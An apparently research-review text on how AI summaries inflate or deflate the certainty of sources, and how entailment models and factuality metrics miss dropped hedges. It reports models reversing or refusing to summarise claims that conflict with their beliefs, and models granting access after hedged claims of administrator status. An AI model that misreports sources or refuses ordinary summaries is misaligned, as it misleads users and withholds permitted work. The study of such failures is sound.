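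Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may cause it, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. They did not test this idea. Another possibility is that the accuracy prompt produced longer summaries. One broad claim is enough for a text to count as generalised, so a longer summary has more chances to include one. Counting broad claims per result instead of per text would help separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, this is another reason to name the property a model should preserve instead of asking for accuracy in general.

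For a human comparison, the researchers used *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new studies for other experts. Its summaries of the 100 clinical articles did not differ significantly from the articles in generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

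When an outcome is common, an odds ratio is much larger than the ratio of the shares, so this does not mean that the models made broad claims five times as often. Llama 3.3's odds ratio against the original abstracts was about 39, but the table shows an increase from 20 to 89, about four and a half times as many.

The odds ratio of 4.85 also depends on which models were tested. GPT-4 Turbo wrote four of the six sets of article summaries, and ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote one each. The odds ratio against the experts ranged from about 2 for one of the GPT-4 Turbo sets to 29 for DeepSeek. No Claude model was in this comparison, although Claude's summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals. The human standard was also high, because the human summaries were written by experts for other experts. University press officers might well have done worse.

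### Do these figures measure certainty?

None of the three categories measures certainty directly. Generics and the present tense affect a claim's scope, which is a separate part of its strength. A generic extends a result from the people studied to a whole category, and the present tense extends it beyond the time of the study. A recommendation turns a result into advice. It may imply confidence in the result, but a writer can also recommend a treatment cautiously.

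The headline measure mostly reflects tense. Generics are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are too. In the breakdown for the older models, the number of summaries that became generalised equals the number that moved from past to present tense, for every model and prompt. Medical journals usually report results in the past tense, so a model that usually summarises in the present tense will get a poor score even if its summaries sound no more certain than the source. The change in tense still matters, because readers in the experiment by Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues thought that present-tense findings applied more widely, though not that they were more credible.

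A summary can become broader and less certain at the same time. One abstract reported that, among patients having hip or knee surgery, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than the drug enoxaparin. Llama 3.3 wrote that the study "suggests" that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots after such operations. The summary drops the 90-day limit and switches to the present tense, but it adds a hedge. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broadened claims often contained words like "suggests" and "may".

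Other examples involve causation. An abstract reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes in women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The study lists this as a change of tense, but the change from association to cause is more serious.

Scope and certainty may also respond differently to a model's settings. *Temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses words, and lowering it from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. In Belem and colleagues' tests, greedy decoding, which is essentially a temperature of 0, made changes in certainty more common. The models and texts differed, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but lowering the temperature to preserve scope may not also preserve certainty.

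### Opinions that become facts

An answer drawn from many documents can also obscure who made a claim. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested this on a typical reporting task, using 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They gave three tools five queries, ranging from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to detailed questions about particular court cases. They ran each query with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except in ChatGPT, which could take no more than 100.

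One researcher checked every sentence of the 40 responses against the documents.

| Tool | Responses | With at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) |

(The paper's results section swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but the rates are the same either way.)

NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages for its answers, did best. Hagar and colleagues credit its citations and retrieval, but ChatGPT also used retrieval. The sample is also small, and if all three tools were equally reliable, a gap at least this large between NotebookLM and the other two combined would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The researchers treat the rates as rough indications.

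Most of the errors were not invented names or figures. Some were unsupported descriptions of a document, such as a remark that an article was "written for a general audience". Others turned an attributed opinion into a general statement. For example, a senator's view at a hearing became an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok. Dropping an attribution like this is inflation, but the paper doesn't count these cases separately, so its overall error rate of 30% doesn't measure how often certainty mismatch occurs.

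Some answers used phrases like "is seen as", which sound cautious but don't say who sees it that way. A reporter needs that attribution to decide how much weight to give the opinion. A citation helps only if the reporter follows it, because a link to a hearing transcript looks the same whether the sentence before it is a senator's opinion or a court's finding.

It can also be hard to tell whether an attribution is missing. Suppose a user asks for the main arguments for banning TikTok, and one item in the answer reads "TikTok endangers national security." In the list, this is clearly someone's argument, but if a reporter copies the sentence into an article, it becomes a statement of fact. This is one more reason to judge an answer as a whole, but a tool that repeats the attribution in every item would be safer to copy from.

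### When the abstract is surer than the study

A text can match a paper's abstract and still sound more certain than the paper's discussion section. This could affect language models in particular, because many articles are behind paywalls and a model may have access only to the abstract. Thelwall argues that such a model could pick up too much certainty from abstracts.

The problem is easy to express with the certainty function *c*:

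*c*(answer) − *c*(discussion) = [*c*(answer) − *c*(abstract)] + [*c*(abstract) − *c*(discussion)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the discussion scores 0.5 for certainty and the abstract 0.8. An answer that copies the abstract also scores 0.8. The first bracket is zero, so a check against the abstract finds no mismatch, but the answer is still 0.3 more certain than the discussion. The researchers, not the model, added that certainty when they wrote their abstract.

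Thelwall had usable scores for about 14,000 articles. He prompted the grading model to name the main result and then rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. Naming the result first makes the three ratings more likely to refer to the same finding. In the humanities and social science journals, the ratings were similar across the three sections, so the abstract may be a fair guide there. In the other six journals, claims were weakest in the discussion and strongest in either the abstract or the conclusion.

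The design leaves a gap in the argument because the grading model never answered a question from an abstract alone. It also had the full text and rated all three sections in one reply, which may have made it more likely to find differences between them. A direct test would give one copy of a model only the abstract and another copy the full article, then compare the certainty of their answers. However, Thelwall cites some independent support from an earlier study of Spanish business journals, which found more hedges in discussions than in conclusions.

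Abstracts can also overgeneralise before a model summarises them. In the data from Peters and Chin-Yee, 108 of the 200 abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. Twenty of those were medical, so the other 88 must have been among the 100 from general science journals. That left almost no room for their measure to detect further broadening in those journals, and a summary that matched such an abstract would count as accurate even if the full paper was much more careful.

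### Weakening what a source asserts

Models also weaken claims. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of how people judge research summaries, cites work by Tang and colleagues in which summaries of medical evidence sometimes overstated results and sometimes made them ambiguous.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models report a claim less faithfully when it contradicts what they have learned. The researchers built 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair follow the same template and present a claim as the conclusion of a large study, but one claim agrees with what models treat as true and the other conflicts with it. They had 22 model versions from eight families summarise every document in one sentence.

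A model judge counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim at full strength, with or without a separate disclaimer. The main measure is

FaithGap = (faithful share for agreeing claims) − (faithful share for conflicting claims).

A model that reports both kinds of claim equally well has a gap of zero. Every model tested had a positive gap, from 3.8 percentage points for an early version of Tulu 3 8B to 32.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

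Weakened certainty accounts for only part of this gap. Disagreement did make GPT-4o hedge more often: it hedged 6.0% of the conflicting claims, compared with 0.4% of the agreeing ones. But it also reversed 8.2% of the conflicting claims, reporting the opposite of what the document stated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarise 19.4% of the documents with conflicting claims, and these refusals can't be certainty mismatches because they don't restate any claims.

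When seven models summarised 328 social media posts containing real health misinformation, their main failure was hedging. Under a plain request, 37% to 46% of summaries were unfaithful, depending on the model. Reversals almost disappeared, occurring in 2 of 4,592 responses. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that informal posts state their claims less forcefully than the invented studies, so models soften the claims instead of reversing them. Because the posts had no matching true versions, it is impossible to tell how much of the hedging was due to disagreement.

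Some of this hedging may not be deflation. The judge's instructions class "according to the document" and "the passage states" as hedges. But if a document itself asserts that a remedy works, "The document states that the remedy works" reports the claim at full strength and attributes it to the document. "The document alleges" is different because "alleges" suggests doubt. In the newsroom study, the error was leaving out such an attribution. The two studies agree that a summary should make clear whose claim it is, but the judge's rule would penalise a summary for doing so.

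These results also qualify the earlier finding that a model's stated view of a claim barely correlated with how it changed the claim's certainty. Belem and colleagues used ordinary scientific findings, which a model may only slightly believe or doubt. The documents in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* included false arithmetic and health misinformation, which contradict things models have learned firmly. The gap was close to zero on historical and political questions, where models had no confident view. A model's beliefs may therefore matter mainly when the source clearly contradicts them.

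### Caution in model-written papers

A model can add caution even when nothing in its material is false. Besides the revision task described earlier, *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* gave 12 models evidence sheets for 16 computer science papers. Each sheet listed the method and all the results, including unfavourable ones, but none of the authors' interpretations. The models then wrote paragraphs of the papers from these sheets.

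A model judge counted *ungrounded qualifications*, which are sentences that restrict or question a claim without support in the material the writer received. The table shows the number per 100 words.

| Paragraph | Authors | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Contribution | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Result analysis | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Discussion | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

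In result analysis and discussion, every model except GPT-6 Astra added fewer ungrounded qualifications than the authors had. The authors' figures are probably too high, because the authors knew about problems that the sheets left out, and the judge had to treat those doubts as ungrounded.

An ungrounded qualification can still be correct. Two doctoral students checked 60 ungrounded qualifications from the revision task against the full papers. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong, and disagreed about the other 5. Many were redundant because the original claim was already limited. In the drug example, a model would add this sort of qualification if it followed "The drug may reduce relapses" with "This does not establish that the drug reduces relapses in all patients."

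Automatic review could encourage writers to qualify their claims heavily. When another model deleted only the qualifying parts of sentences, two AI reviewers lowered their soundness scores by an average of 1.12 points out of 10. Longer deletions lowered scores more, so part of the drop may reflect lost content. Still, a writer who picks the draft with the best AI review would tend to pick the one with more qualifications, although readers in the same study found heavily qualified text harder to read.

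### When an added hedge is a correction

An added hedge can mismatch the source's certainty and still correct an overstatement. The two students compared GPT-6 Astra's revisions with the full papers. All 20 changes to claims they both considered overstated or contradicted were warranted, and all 4 changes to claims they both considered supported were unnecessary.

The authors had written that summaries from the journal *eLife* simplify the original papers more than other summaries do, and the readability scores in their paper confirmed it. In one of the unnecessary changes, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the comparison did not establish this. The model had received only one paragraph, without the scores. Selecting part of a document can therefore hide support for a claim as well as doubt about it.

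Suppose that an abstract reads "The drug prevents relapses" and a model cites it for "The drug may prevent relapses." There are three cases:

- **The discussion section has "may".** The model's sentence is less certain than the abstract but matches the fuller account. The hedge is justified, and the citation should point to the discussion.
- **The paper expresses no doubt, but the trial had only 12 patients.** The hedge is sensible, but it misreports the authors by making them look more careful than they were.
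- **The paper expresses no doubt, and several large trials support it.** The hedge is plain deflation and corrects nothing.

For the small trial, the model can be faithful and critical if it separates the report from the criticism: "The authors report that the drug prevents relapses. The trial had only 12 patients, so this is uncertain." Readers can then see what the authors claimed and where the doubt comes from. Zahraei and colleagues count a summary with a separate disclaimer as faithful for this reason.

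When the researchers told models to report only what the document stated, without adding knowledge or opinion, most models became more faithful. But Gemma 3 12B had often handled documents about social bias by reporting the claim and adding a disclaimer. The instruction stopped the disclaimers, and the share of its responses to those documents that were faithful fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. A better prompt might ask for the document's claim at its original strength and allow comments in a separate sentence.

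The right answer also depends on the request. Someone who asks for a summary of the paper wants the authors' claim, with their degree of certainty. If the question is whether the drug works, the reader wants a judgement of the evidence, and an answer more cautious than the paper may be more useful, as long as it doesn't attribute the extra caution to the authors.

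## Whether entailment models notice hedges

Programs that check a claim against its source often use *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding how one text bears on the truth of another. The source passage is the *premise* and the claim is the *hypothesis*. An NLI model labels the pair *entailment* if the premise justifies concluding that the hypothesis is true, *contradiction* if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and *neutral* if it does neither.

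Critics often say that entailment models largely ignore hedges. If they are right, a checker built on NLI would accept "The drug may reduce relapses" as support for "The drug reduces relapses" and miss the added confidence. A dropped hedge can pass either because the model made a mistake or because the definition of the task allows it.

### Strict and loose entailment

A premise strictly entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every situation where the premise is. For example, "The drug halved relapses" strictly entails "The drug reduced relapses". But "The drug may reduce relapses" does not entail "The drug reduces relapses", since a researcher could truthfully write "may" about a drug that later turns out to be useless.

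Most NLI research uses a looser definition, which Dagan and colleagues wrote for a textual-entailment competition in the 2000s. A premise entails a hypothesis if a person reading the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true. *Blindness to Modality Helps Entailment Graph Mining* (Guillou, Bijl de Vroe and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition and gives the example that being elected President entails running for President. The inference assumes a democratic election, so it fails the strict test, but few readers would object to it.

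A threshold makes the difference explicit. Let P(*h* | *p*) be the probability that a reader gives to hypothesis *h* after reading premise *p*. Loose entailment requires

P(*h* | *p*) ≥ *t*

for some *t* below 1, while strict entailment leaves no room for doubt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers give "The drug reduces relapses" a probability of 0.75 after reading "probably reduces" and 0.4 after reading "may reduce". If *t* is 0.5, the "probably" sentence entails the bare claim and the "may" sentence does not. If *t* is 0.9, neither does. The phrase "most likely" doesn't settle where *t* lies, so two careful annotators could disagree about "probably" without either making a mistake.

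The loose definition of entailment therefore allows a claim to be somewhat more certain than its source. A summary that drops "probably" from a GRADE statement misreports the certainty of the evidence, but a model that labels the pair as entailment may be applying the definition correctly.

Ross and Pavlick (2019), in *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, trace the two definitions to a disagreement about what NLI is for. On the sentence-meaning view, a model should capture what follows from the words in any context, while on the speaker-meaning view, it should capture what a reader would take the writer to mean. Ross and Pavlick take the second view and observe that the major NLI datasets reflect it too, because they favour informal, natural inferences. A model trained on such data learns to infer what people infer, including anything they infer by overlooking a hedge.

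### Dropping a hedge and adding one

Even under the strict definition, entailment treats the two directions of mismatch differently. "May reduce" does not entail "reduces", but "reduces" is normally taken to entail "may reduce", because anything that is true is also possible. The table applies the strict definition in both directions.

| Source passage | Claim | Source entails claim? | Claim entails source? | Mismatch |
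|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug may reduce relapses | The drug reduces relapses | No | Yes | Inflation |
| The drug reduces relapses | The drug may reduce relapses | Yes | No | Deflation |
| The drug may reduce relapses | It is possible that the drug reduces relapses | Yes | Yes | None |
| The drug may reduce relapses | The drug may lower blood pressure | No | No | Different statements |

A checker normally tests only whether the source entails the claim. With a perfect model, it would flag a claim that is more certain than the source and pass one that is less certain. The less certain claim still misleads readers, who assume that the writer would have used a stronger word if the evidence supported it. The test misses this because the weaker word suggests doubt without entailing it. A writer can say "The drug may reduce relapses, and in fact it does" without contradiction.

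Testing entailment in both directions would catch deflation when the source and the claim are single sentences that differ only in certainty. It would not work for most summaries. Summaries leave out parts of the source, so testing whether the summary entails the source would flag nearly all of them.

The correct label for a dropped hedge is neutral, because "may reduce" does not rule out "reduces". A checker that flags only contradictions will therefore miss dropped hedges, however accurate its model is.

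### Verbs such as "suggest" and "know"

Ross and Pavlick tested whether NLI models can distinguish verbs that imply the statement after them is true from verbs that don't. They took 1,498 sentences from MultiNLI, a large NLI dataset, covering 137 verbs followed by "that" or "to". They used each sentence as a premise and the clause after the verb as the hypothesis. For example, they paired "He realized that he had to leave this house" with "He had to leave this house". They also negated every premise, which brought the total to 2,996 pairs. Three people rated each pair from −2 (the hypothesis is definitely not true) to 2 (definitely true).

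People often treated a statement as true even when the verb didn't guarantee it. When they read "The GAO has indicated that it is unwilling to compromise", they gave an average rating of 1.7 to the inference that the agency was unwilling. That seems reasonable, since an agency is in a position to know its own intentions. It would be less reasonable to make the same kind of inference when a small trial has "indicated" that a drug works.

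The model was BERT, a neural language model from 2018, which Ross and Pavlick trained on MultiNLI, leaving out the test sentences. They divided the human ratings into three equal ranges to match the three NLI labels. In premises without negation, BERT agreed with people on 62% of sentences with verbs such as "know" and "realize". It agreed on only 21% of sentences with verbs that leave open whether the clause after them is true, a group of 93 verbs that includes "suggest", "indicate", "think" and "hope". Ross and Pavlick attribute the low score to BERT exaggerating people's tendency to infer that the clause is true. Where people's ratings ranged from doubtful to sure, BERT usually predicted entailment with over 99% confidence.

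BERT did respond to the verbs, but it treated "suggest" as if it entailed the rest of the sentence. When the researchers replaced the main verb of other sentences with "forget to" or "fail to", BERT's predictions shifted almost all the way to those it normally made for these verbs. It also distinguished "forget to" from "forget that", and its predictions changed less when the new verb appeared in the hypothesis instead of the premise.

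### Clauses inside doubtful sentences

*Evaluating BERT for natural language inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2019) used the CommitmentBank, a collection of short passages from news, fiction and conversation. Each passage contains a clause that depends on a verb such as "think" or "know", inside a question, negation, conditional or modal phrase. At least eight people rated how committed the speaker was to the clause, from −3 (certain that it is false) to 3 (certain that it is true). For example, a speaker who asks "Would you say that Abie was clever?" is not committed either way on whether Abie was clever.

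The table gives results on the 250 test passages. F1 is another name for the F-score, here averaged over the three labels.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| BERT trained on MultiNLI only | 66.7 |
| Five hand-written rules | 71.3 |
| BERT trained on the CommitmentBank only | 81.2 |
| BERT trained on both | 85.3 |
| People | 95.8 |

The 85% is evidence that BERT can learn to handle such clauses from 250 training examples. Without those examples, it did worse than a set of five rules, one of which labels every clause under a negation as a contradiction. The errors were also systematic, with the best model scoring 89.4 where the rules gave the right label and 68.5 where they did not. In one mistake, a nonhuman narrator wonders whether people "really thought I was Franz Kafka", and the model predicted that he was Kafka.

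The CommitmentBank is a poor test for dropped hedges. Only 16 of the 250 test passages are neutral, the label that a dropped hedge should get, and every model did badly on them. Neutral passages are scarce because Jiang and de Marneffe kept a passage as neutral only if at least 80% of its ratings were exactly zero, which excludes passages where readers thought the clause was probably true.

The other problem is that modal words often signal *entailment* in this dataset. "The doctor might notice that the drug reduces relapses" (an invented example) implies that the drug does reduce relapses, whether or not the doctor notices. More than half of the entailment items in the training data have a modal of this kind, and one of the five rules labels all modal items as entailment. A model that overapplied this rule would wrongly conclude from "The drug might reduce relapses" that the drug does reduce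 them.

### Deleting an adverb

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) ran the most direct test in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. They wrote 100 pairs in which the hypothesis repeats the premise without its adverb of uncertainty. For example, they paired the premise "These persons were allegedly inhabiting the home" with the hypothesis "These persons were inhabiting the home". They combined each pair with nine adverbs, including "possibly", "allegedly", "reportedly" and "probably", to make 900 items. They then asked the models whether the second text was true, false or neutral given the first, defining neutral as "you can't tell".

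| Model | True | Neutral (correct) | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 77.6% | 4.7% | 17.8% |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | 79.9% | 9.1% | 11.0% |
| ChatGPT, June 2023 | 34% | 19% | 47% |
| Llama 2 70B | 89.9% | 9.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 61% | 38% | 1% |
| People | 0% | 100% | 0% |

(The figures for people, both GPT-4 versions and the June version of ChatGPT come from samples of 100 items.)

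For certainty mismatch, the "true" column matters more than accuracy, because a checker that flags every claim its model doesn't label "true" would catch a dropped hedge even if the model wrongly answered "false". With the June version of ChatGPT, such a checker would miss 34% of the dropped hedges, although only 19% of the model's answers were correct. With the other models, it would miss between 30% and 90%.

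Some of these answers might be correct under the loose definition, because "probably" arguably makes a statement most likely true. Suppose we also generously accept "true" for "presumably", "reportedly" and "seemingly", which together with "probably" account for 400 of the 900 items. Llama 2 answered "true" for about 809 items, so at least 409 of these must come from the other 500. It therefore answered "true" for at least 82% of the pairs with weaker adverbs such as "possibly" and "allegedly". The same calculation gives at least 60% for GPT-3.5.

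People always chose neutral when "can't tell" was one of three options, but on Ross and Pavlick's five-point scale they leaned towards believing unsupported statements. The sentences also differed, so the format may not be the only reason for the different results. Still, anyone collecting human labels for hedged premises should expect the wording of the question to affect how strictly people read.

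Neutral is always the correct answer on the adverb test, so a model that answered "neutral" to everything would get a perfect score. The March version of GPT-4 did best on the adverbs, at 70%, but on other pairs it recognised only 39% of simple entailments from a specific statement to a more general one, compared with 89% for people. Its adverb score may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to answer "true".

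Asking ChatGPT to reason step by step had a similar effect. Its accuracy on the adverbs rose from 9% to 47%, but its accuracy on some obvious inferences fell from 53% to 7%. In those pairs, the hypothesis only replaces a phrase with "someone" or "something", as in "Sam violated something". A checker with that prompt would catch more dropped hedges but also flag many faithful claims.

Basmov and colleagues also put premises under non-factive verbs such as "hope". For example, "I hope the princess has given birth" leaves open whether anyone has given birth, so the right answer is neutral. The June version of GPT-4 answered "true" for 97% of a sample of such pairs, while people chose neutral for all the pairs they judged. The loose definition does not easily explain this error, because hoping for something does not make it likely.

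### Matching words to probabilities

The tests so far measure whether a model notices a hedge at all. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) tested whether models can tell how strong a hedge is. They used sentence pairs for which people had estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true given the premise. They then put a probability phrase in front of each hypothesis and used a survey of 123 people to translate the phrases into numbers. The median for "highly likely", for example, was 0.90.

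Each item offered a right phrase and a wrong one, which expressed probabilities at least 40 percentage points apart. Given a premise about a man in a white shirt taking a picture, a model should choose "It is certain that a man takes a picture" over "It is unlikely that a man takes a picture". RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI chose correctly 54.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored 89.5%. After training on examples of this task, RoBERTa scored 84.4%.

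A model that applies strict entailment correctly could still fail this test. If the man is certainly taking a picture, it is also true that he *may* be taking one, so a phrase the test counts as wrong, such as "maybe", would still follow from the premise. Because the test penalises deflation, which strict entailment permits, it is a better measure of whether a model can match levels of certainty than of whether it can recognise entailment.

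Sileo and Moens also tested whether models can combine probabilities, for example by recognizing that if one event is likely and another is impossible, the two together are not likely. The MultiNLI model scored 49.2% on the simpler combinations and 41.7% on the harder ones. Versions of RoBERTa trained for each task reached 97.8% and 91.1%, so a small model can evidently learn to use words like "likely" when trained to. Training on combinations also improved scores on matching phrases to probabilities, though only to about 62%.

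### Evidence on newer models

A brief literature search found no repeat of the adverb test on models from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. The GPT-4 versions that Basmov and colleagues tested are more than three years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Two papers from 2026 address closely related questions but do not settle this one.

*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tests whether five models grant access to someone after a hedged remark that the person is an administrator. When the hedge was "probably", "may" or "might", they granted access in 0% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. When it was "reportedly", four of them granted access in 81% of cases, about as often as for a plain assertion, and the fifth in 68%. So the models respond to "may", but hardly at all to "reportedly". But granting access is riskier than choosing a label, so a model could refuse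 access to someone who is "probably" an administrator and still label the bare claim as entailed.

In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) studies how AI systems rewrite conversations as stored memories. In the opening example, "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" becomes a dated record that Alice has administrator status. Kwon gave model judges 44 real rewrites, 20 of them faulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 6 of the faulty rewrites (30%) and Claude Sonnet 5 caught 10 (50%), with few or no false alarms.

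Haiku 4.5 caught 92% of the faulty rewrites in a set of 46 examples written to be difficult for Kwon's own rule-based tool. The same model can therefore appear weak or strong at this task depending on the test set. Kwon was also comparing the judges with his tool, which checks for lost attributions, conditions and dates as well as lost hedges, so the scores may not reflect hedges alone.

In a separate test, a language model read one sentence at a time and judged whether it contained a hedge. The model found 79% of the hedges that experts had marked. A model that recognises hedges well may therefore still give the wrong entailment label when a rewrite drops one.

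### What stress tests of factuality metrics leave out

*Factual-consistency metrics* score how well a summary agrees with its source. Some, such as SummaC, use NLI models directly. Others, such as AlignScore and MiniCheck, use models trained for the purpose. MiniCheck is a comparatively small model that judges whether a document supports a sentence. Researchers have tested these metrics extensively, but mostly to see whether they react to changes that don't matter, rather than whether they miss important ones.

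Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, had GPT-4o edit summaries of stories, legal judgments and computer science papers in seven ways that should preserve their meaning:

- paraphrasing
- simplifying sentences
- replacing words with synonyms
- using a smaller vocabulary
- rewriting statements as equivalent negations
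- shortening the summary
- adding an unrelated sentence from the source

A good metric should give the same score before and after each of the seven edits. MiniCheck's scores hardly changed, except that negations lowered them, most of all in the legal texts. The other metrics were less stable. But none of the edits deliberately changes a hedge, so a stable score could mean that MiniCheck captures the text's meaning or that it is insensitive to small words.

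The test may even favor metrics that are insensitive to hedges. Belem and colleagues found that language models changed the certainty of many scientific sentences when paraphrasing them. If GPT-4o did the same when making the test's "meaning-preserving" edits, some of those edits dropped or added a hedge, and a metric that is sensitive to hedges would look unstable. Mujahid and colleagues checked the edits, but they used an NLI model, which might have missed these changes.

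Their scoring method has another weakness for this purpose. Because many metrics can't process a long document at once, the method retrieves the source passages *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ most similar to each summary sentence *s* and keeps the best score that a metric *M* gives:

score(*s*) = max *M*(*s*, *d*ᵢ), over *i* = 1, …, *k*.

Suppose an abstract states "The drug reduces relapses" and the discussion section adds "The drug may reduce relapses, but the trial was small". The summary sentence "The drug reduces relapses" might score 0.95 against the abstract and 0.30 against the discussion (invented scores). The method keeps only the 0.95, so the doubt in the discussion has no effect. It then averages over all summary sentences, so one inflated claim in a 20-sentence summary can lower the final score by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This summary would therefore pass even if the metric detected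 every hedge.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, give more reason for suspicion. They used a simple classifier trained on surface features, such as word overlap, to separate easy summaries from hard ones. All six metrics they tested, including MiniCheck, did worse on the summaries whose surface features were misleading. For most metrics, adding a random source sentence to a faulty summary often raised the score as much as correcting the error did. A few copied sentences could likewise raise the score of a summary that overstates its source's certainty.

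Prompting a large model avoided most of these problems but introduced another. When a source contradicted well-known facts, GPT-4o mini scored the true but unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases. It made such errors in only 0.2% of cases when the source was accurate. The error is rare, but it matters for certainty because a model may accept "The drug reduces relapses" when the drug is well known to work, even if the wording in the source is "may reduce".

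### Why a model might miss a hedge

Training data is the simplest explanation. Sileo and Moens counted 814 uses of "probably" in MultiNLI's more than 400,000 sentence pairs, or about one in every 500 pairs. Probably few of these pairs differ only in the hedge. Annotators wrote the MultiNLI hypotheses to fit a given label, and someone who needs a neutral hypothesis is more likely to add a new detail than to delete "may". A model could therefore do well on the dataset without learning what a dropped hedge means. The large gains after training on suitable examples support this explanation.

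The models do seem to have the information they need. In *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) tested whether models represent "may" differently when it expresses doubt and when it gives permission. They averaged a model's internal vectors for each sense, then assigned new examples to the closer average. On sentences with a clear context, this method correctly classified 95% to 100% of the uses of "may" in RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia, none of which had NLI training. Training for NLI may not teach a model to use this distinction. When Jiang and de Marneffe froze their NLI-trained BERT and used a classifier to detect whether a clause was under a modal or a negation, the classifier always predicted "negation".

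Entailment models may also miss hedges if they rely on word overlap. The source "The drug may reduce relapses" and the claim "The drug reduces relapses" share four of five distinct words once we ignore endings, a Jaccard similarity of 0.80. The faithful paraphrase "Patients taking it might relapse less often" shares only one of eleven with the source, a similarity of 0.09. A model that relied on overlap would score the inflated claim higher.

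Similarity measures based on meaning have the same problem. In *Manufactured Confidence*, a retrieval model scored hedged versions of a confident statement as similar to it as a confident paraphrase (0.90 for both). A simple classifier could still separate hedged from confident versions perfectly using the same vectors.

But overlap can't explain everything. Basmov and colleagues point out that putting a premise inside a longer sentence lowers its overlap with the hypothesis, yet several models then predicted entailment *more* often. A separate test of ChatGPT, using sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on overlap, also found that overlap had little effect. Overlap better explains the results of older metrics such as SummaC than those of large models that answer a prompt.

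The three entailment labels don't record how much a claim has been inflated. Dropping "probably" and dropping "possibly" both count as neutral under the strict definition, although dropping "possibly" inflates the claim far more. Training on these labels doesn't reward a model for learning the difference. Some datasets use probabilities instead, including the 55,000 training pairs that Sileo and Moens drew on, but the standard ones use labels.

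### When ignoring hedges helps

Systems do better on some tasks when they ignore hedges. Guillou and colleagues studied *entailment graphs*, which store rules such as "being elected President entails running for President". A program builds the graph from news by counting which names appear with which verbs. If nearly everyone who is elected President also runs, but many who run are never elected, the program infers that being elected entails running.

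Speculation should make this method less accurate, because it treats a report that Clinton "might be president" like a report that she is. To test this, Guillou and colleagues built one graph from all 40.7 million statements in their news collection and another from the 85% without modal verbs, conditionals or attributions such as "journalists said". They built a third from a random 85% of all statements, to separate the effect of hedges from the effect of having less data. The scores below combine precision and recall, and higher is better.

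| Graph | General test | Direction of entailment | Sports results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All statements | 0.190 | 0.163 | 0.453 |
| Random 85% | 0.184 | 0.157 | 0.422 |
| Plain assertions only | 0.171 | 0.136 | 0.468 |

On the general tests, removing the hedged statements hurt performance more than removing the same share at random. Guillou and colleagues suggest that journalists tend to mention a possible event when it is already likely. One article reported that Michael Dell "will buy" the company Dell, and another reported a day later that he had bought it. The hedged sentence was good evidence about which people and companies go with "buy". Sport was the exception, because journalists speculate about both teams winning and only one can. A program that ignores "could" will record the same team as both winning and losing the same match, and may infer that winning entails losing.

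This result concerns general rules about verbs rather than checking one claim against one passage. But it does show that a developer who picks the system with the best overall score may get one that ignores hedges. The same could happen with factuality metrics if their benchmarks contain few dropped hedges.

### How far the charge holds

NLI models and chatbots up to 2023 appear to have often accepted an unhedged claim from a hedged source unless they had been trained on that distinction. But even the older NLI models did not ignore hedges entirely. BERT's predictions changed with the verb, RoBERTa learned to match probability phrases from examples, and the better GPT-4 version rejected most claims that dropped the adverb. The adverb test is the best evidence because it changes only the hedge.

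The evidence doesn't settle whether MiniCheck and current language models detect hedges. A metric can be stable under paraphrase without detecting them, and a model that refuses access to someone who "may" be an administrator might still accept the unhedged claim that the person is one. Anyone who relies on such a checker should test it on sentences that differ only in certainty. Wang and colleagues built suitable pairs, each with a warranted claim and a version that goes beyond its evidence in one respect.

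The test should also include exact copies of source sentences, as a test with human raters should, to catch a checker that answers "not supported" too often. If a checker flags 70 of 100 claims with a dropped hedge but also 60 of 100 exact copies, most of the 70 flags are not due to the missing hedge.

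## Testing whether a source supports a claim at its stated strength

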